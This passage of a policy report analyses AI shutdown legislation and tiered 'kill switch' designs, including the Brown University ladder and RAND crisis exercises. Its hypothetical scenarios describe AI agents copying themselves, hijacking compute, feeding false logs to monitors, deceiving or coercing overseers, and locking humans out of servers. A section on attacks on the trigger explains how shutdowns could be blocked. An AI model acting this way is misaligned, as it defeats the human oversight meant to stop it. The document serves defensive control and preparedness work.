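Federal and state powers could also conflict. As introduced, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block California's 48-hour deadline even if it left the state's shutdown power alone. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast, but she had not published the corresponding bill text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would both let the federal government block models and override state AI laws.

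*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's outline. Bureau of AI reports that the bill would give the government emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and would let states adopt stronger protections. As worded, this authority would not require an incident, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency power. The sponsors have so far published only an outline, which does not define "immediate" or specify who decides.

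If two governments can each order a model to be shut down, a company that satisfies one may still be under an order from the other. For example, a federal decision that the danger has passed would not necessarily end a California order. The legislation would need to settle which authority leads in an emergency and whether both must approve a restart.

As of 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass, it will lapse when a new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, which improves the bill's prospects. Reintroducing it would also give him a chance to rewrite the testing exclusion and let the Secretary order mild measures on a credible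 risk.

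## Tiered designs and how they could fail

If Congress let officials order mild measures in response to a credible risk, someone would still have to define the steps and the evidence each one requires. Researchers have published several tiered designs since 2023, and one software company sells a simple automatic version.

### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed that developers prepare a range of measures in case a model proves dangerous after release. They sorted the measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, removal of particular capabilities, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) took up the same range, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses the term "deployment-corrections" for its graduated measures.

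O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly for developers, but an appendix gives cloud companies a role as third parties. A cloud company knows who rents its machines, so it could help trace a harmful model whose owner is unknown, and then stop it. The appendix also calls for a direct "phone line" between cloud companies and law enforcement, so orders would arrive faster.

The paper recommends automatic triggers where a person would be too slow, for example when someone is copying a model's weights out of the company. It also recommends manual triggers for dangers that no threshold covers. It leaves open who should hold the authority but describes one way to share it, Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the line. If a developer, a cloud company and an agency could each pause an AI agent, one party's inattention would no longer delay a shutdown, but a false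 alarm at any of the three could pause the agent unnecessarily.

In one hypothetical case, a model gains computing power by hijacking requests that customers send to other copies of it. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of answers have nothing to do with the question, and the share rises to 30 per cent over the next hour. When customers mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic trigger cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m., the night team has concluded that someone hacked the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down without asking them.

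The 3 per cent limit is looser than it appears, because people see only about a tenth of the bad answers and the rest go to other software. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all answers, complaints can reach at most 1.5 per cent when 15 per cent of answers are bad. They would reach the limit only when 30 per cent of answers were bad, late in the second hour. If complaints were counted as a share of the answers people saw, they would have reached the limit in the first hour.

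### The Brown University ladder

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) set out six tiers of response to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. The paper, which Brown University published in October, concentrates on the last tier, cutting off the system's electricity.

| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
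| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
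| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, shared data centres | Officials must reach many companies, one missed path is enough for the agent, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

Officials would need the sixth rung only if the five milder ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act, because the system is acting on its own. The system may have turned its developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the system has crossed the threshold.

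A hostile system could cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, breaking into the computers that carry the order, or falsifying the monitor's records. Multiplying the four small probabilities together would therefore greatly underestimate the risk. If each failure had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, all four would coincide in one of every 10,000 emergencies, but a system capable of arranging them could make them coincide in most emergencies.

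The fourth failure is deciding too slowly, which can happen even if every switch works, and more careful criteria may not prevent it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, which officials apply in sequence to decide whether to involve other countries. A sequence makes the decision easier to explain afterwards, but each step takes time. At ten minutes a step, all eight would take 80 minutes, nearly half of the three hours the invoice agent needed to copy itself.

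The Brown paper illustrates the ladder with a moderately dangerous agent rather than a national catastrophe, in which officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside. In its example, a mid-sized firm adapts a leading model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't detect the break-ins. The model's developer has no control over the firm's version, and nobody has a complete list of the credentials the agent has created.

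Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to such an agent quickly. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts. A court order would work only if the agent could not move to other machines before the order arrived.

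The six rungs are ordered roughly from precise to blunt, but that order won't suit every case. Feldgoise and colleagues note that different incidents need different switches. Blocking an address or an account may stop a malicious customer, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broad measures at once. In the Brown scenario, the data centre could disconnect only the machines the firm rents. Disconnecting machines is on a higher rung than shutting down the underlying model for every customer, but here it would do less damage. Officials should therefore be free to choose the measure that fits the incident without first trying every milder one.

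### Preparedness and crisis exercises

Officials have no agreed point at which to start using any of these measures. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures.

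The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale that could be a starting point. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, and Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed and few options for containment remain. If the most severe measure were reserved for Level 5, shutdown would come only after control had failed, so severe measures have to be available by Level 4 at the latest.

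RAND has also tested how officials might decide in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that used the same scenario. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

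Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if an AI agent was, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. This is a good reason to let the mild tiers of a trigger work without attribution and to require attribution for the severe ones.

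In all four exercises, participants asked how to shut down particular systems without shutting down all of them, and they thought the government's current ability to do this was poor. They also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telecommunications networks that officials would use to coordinate a response.

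These exercises show what experienced people think they lack, but not which trigger would work. No group had a tiered trigger to try, and by the second half the agents had spread so far that any shutdown would have been late. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games gives better evidence that agreement is slow. In seven games, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI facilities, and they struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response quickly enough to be useful. However, the adversary was a government, and the players were not deciding whether to stop an AI system.

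### A tiered trigger already on sale

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, offers customers an automatic tiered trigger. Its customers write the conditions that start an AI agent, and a badly written condition can start the agent on the same record (a support request, for example) again and again. The customer pays each time. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes how the company's software deals with this:

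1. The software logs every start.
2. Once a day, a separate program looks for records on which the same condition started the agent five times within 24 hours. If it finds at least 25 such records, the day counts as a breach.
3. After one day of breach, the program emails the people who created the condition and the agent. After a second consecutive day, it sends a stronger warning.
4. After a third day it sends a final warning and, if the customer has chosen the "enforce" setting, switches the condition off.

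The default setting only sends the warnings. If nobody reads them, the agent keeps running and the customer keeps paying. A customer can also switch the condition back on without showing that anyone has corrected it, which restarts the count at day one.

This trigger controls waste rather than catastrophe. It can be slow because a customer can tolerate some unnecessary charges and might lose more if a useful agent were disabled by mistake. At the default thresholds, a condition must start the agent at least 375 times over three days before the software will switch it off. A condition that started the agent four times on each of 1,000 records would produce 4,000 starts a day without ever causing a breach. But a daily check would have been far too slow to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in under 13 hours.

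### An illustrative four-tier design

The following design is an example for systems like the invoice agent. No government or company has adopted it, and its times are placeholders that a real agency would have to test.

| | Tier 1: isolate | Tier 2: pause | Tier 3: shut down the model | Tier 4: disconnect the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cloud company's software blocks the agent's outside connections | Cloud company suspends the agent and saves its work | Developer stops the model for all but listed essential users | Data centre cuts the network and all power, including backup |
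| Evidence required | One alarm, or five minutes of silence from the monitor | An alarm that nobody has explained | Two independent sources, one of them beyond the system's reach, that implicate the model | Tier 3 has failed or can't work, and officials know where the machines are |
| Who decides | Nobody; the rule is automatic | Duty officer | Head of the agency or a named deputy | Minister or a named deputy |
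| Time allowed | One minute | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| If nobody decides | The block takes effect anyway | The pause takes effect | No shutdown; tier 2 stays in force | No disconnection; tier 3 stays in force |
| Expiry | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Restart condition | Duty officer accepts an explanation of the alarm | Operator explains the cause and corrects it | Outside testers confirm that the developer has removed the cause | Inspectors find no copy still running |

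If nobody makes a decision, the default at the two lower tiers is to stop the agent, and the default at the two upper tiers is to leave the wider system running. This follows the escalation rule, because a mistaken pause may make one firm miss a morning's deliveries, while a mistaken shutdown affects every customer of the model.

An operator that meets the restart condition can resume before the order expires. Officials must renew the order with fresh evidence by the expiry date, or it lapses. Forgetting to renew an order could release a dangerous agent, so the system would warn both the official and her superior beforehand.

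#### A fast emergency

Suppose the invoice agent starts copying itself at 1.20 a.m. and needs three hours to finish. The monitor raises the alarm at 2 a.m., and within a minute the cloud company's software blocks the agent's outside connections. The duty officer is asleep and misses the call. The pause takes effect at 2.30 a.m. without any action from her.

A second call wakes her at 2.50. The cloud company's traffic records show agents at two other firms contacting the same unfamiliar server, and the developer's logs show all three agents carrying out the same copying instructions. At 3.10 she passes this evidence to the head of the agency. He orders a shutdown at 3.40, and the developer completes it ten minutes later. If the other two agents also began at 1.20, the shutdown is half an hour early. The official lost two hours in the original example finding someone who could act, but here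 the cloud company has agreed to the rule in advance, so the first agent loses its connections while she is still asleep.

#### A false alarm

Now suppose the same alarm comes from a security exercise. The software blocks the connections at 2.01. The duty officer telephones the logistics firm's night contact, who explains the exercise at 2.20. The officer checks his account against the cloud company's records and restores the connections at 2.25. The agent has been offline for 24 minutes, and the morning's deliveries leave on time.

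If neither she nor the contact had answered, the agent would have stayed paused until the firm's staff arrived, and the deliveries would have failed. If the firm had one false alarm a month and nobody answered one in four of them, it would lose three mornings a year. It could avoid most of that loss by paying someone to answer the phone at night.

American air defence contained a much more dangerous false alarm in a similar way. On 9 November 1979, a simulated missile attack recorded for an exercise went out by mistake as a real warning, and aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, checks exposed the error in less than six minutes and commanders recalled the aircraft. None of them carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert. The military could reverse its first response, and the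 checks finished before anyone took a graver step.

### Emergencies faster than the ladder

If the invoice agent needed only 30 minutes to copy itself, it would finish at 1.50 a.m., ten minutes before the alarm, so no tier could stop it in time. The firm could prevent this by letting the agent connect only to approved servers from the start, so that containment doesn't depend on detection. It would then have to approve each new supplier's server before the agent could use it, which would make the agent slower and less useful.

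Officials can also meet every deadline and still act too late. If the invoice emergency went through every tier in order and each decision took the full time allowed, the order to disconnect the machines would come 220 minutes after the start, 40 minutes too late. Officials should be able to go straight to any tier for which they already have the required evidence. The duty officer could also be allowed to order a tier 3 shutdown for a few hours without anyone else's approval, like the night team leader in O'Brien and colleagues' example. Both changes save time by removing a check, so some false alarms that would have ended at tier 1 would instead shut down the model for everyone.

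### Pressure to stay on a low tier

A mild measure can give developers and officials a reason to put off a severe one. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to hesitate to shut a system down because doing so breaks customers' software, may breach contracts, and can send customers to a less cautious competitor. Officials feel a similar pressure to delay. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank were still preparing an informal measure when the bank failed.

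Some reluctance to escalate to a shutdown is justified, because a shutdown prevents less additional harm once a milder measure is working. The law could distinguish this judgement from mere delay by requiring officials, when a tier's time limit expires, to escalate, lift the measure or give written reasons for keeping it. But some officials would then escalate on weak evidence to avoid blame, and others would lift a measure too early to avoid the paperwork.

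O'Brien and colleagues also suggest reducing the developer's loss from withdrawing a model. Shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurance clubs, and AI developers could do the same to cover part of the cost. Members would have to pay premiums, and a developer with generous cover would have less reason to prevent faults that lead to withdrawal.

### Attacks on the trigger

An attacker may want to cause a shutdown. In O'Brien and colleagues' night-time case, the automatic limit depends on customers' complaints. A competitor or an extortionist with enough accounts could mark good answers as unsatisfactory until complaints passed 3 per cent, and the service would then cut off nearly everyone.

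An attacker, or the AI system itself, may want to prevent a shutdown. A Washington Examiner article criticizing kill switches opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that required those passwords would be useless, but a cloud company could still disconnect the servers through equipment that the AI doesn't control.

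An attacker might try to set off a trigger falsely or to block it, and an evidence rule that makes one harder makes the other easier. If any one alarm is enough, an attacker can easily set off the trigger but must silence every monitor to block it. Requiring two sources to agree makes false alarms harder to stage, but an attacker can then block the trigger by silencing either source. In the illustrative design, one alarm is therefore enough to isolate an agent, while a shutdown requires two sources. An attacker could still cause repeated isolations, and after enough interruptions the firm might ask for a looser limit.

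An attacker could also exploit the defaults. A tier 3 shutdown requires an order, so an attacker who kept the agency's head from deciding would prevent it. Naming deputies in different places and giving them a separate communications network would make that harder. But the network would cost money, and each deputy would be another person an attacker could deceive or coerce into ordering a false shutdown.

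Because tier 1 blocks connections before any pause, it also weakens the magnet effect: an agent that hurried to escape would gain little.

### Services that can't stop

Hospitals and power companies may depend on the model that an official wants to shut down. O'Brien and colleagues propose a list of essential users who keep their access while everyone else loses it. In their night-time case, those users kept receiving unrelated answers to about 15 per cent of their requests until the full shutdown. A hospital might be safer with no answer than with a wrong one it didn't notice. In another of their cases, the developer refuses to exempt anyone, because attackers could break into the exempt accounts and continue their attack through them.

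Their other remedy is a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Developers could require one in their contracts with essential users. Those users would have to pay for a second system they rarely need and keep staff trained to use it. An earlier model from the same developer is the cheapest fallback but may share the fault. In the night-time case, the developer leaves its earlier models off until it can check them for the same behaviour, so a hospital that had planned to fall back on one would have no service.

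### Untested switches

A tiered design can look complete even when half of its measures don't work. The Future Society's (2026) report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting about serious AI incidents, found that "response capacity exists on paper only". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent, but gives no details that others could learn from.

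Most known exercises rehearse decisions without testing equipment. At the first federal exercise on AI security incidents, in June 2024, more than 50 experts spent four hours working through how to share information, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played Cabinet members. OpenAI told Axios that teams in its own exercises "discuss and work through" possible scenarios. Such discussions can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not that a data centre's generators will start when the grid connection fails.

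The remedy for untested shutdown procedures is to stop real systems on a schedule. A developer could shut down a small share of its machines every quarter, and an agency could call its contacts at 3 a.m. without warning. Disconnecting a whole building would be the most informative test but also the most expensive, so an operator might do it only before the building opens or during planned maintenance.

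Someone could also mistake a drill for a real emergency, as happened in 1979. Eurasia Review's article on military exercises recommends labels that stay attached to every simulated report, and credentials that work only for the exercise and then expire. An agency that followed this advice would need two sets of credentials for its shutdown orders, and its officers would have to rehearse finding the right set in an emergency.
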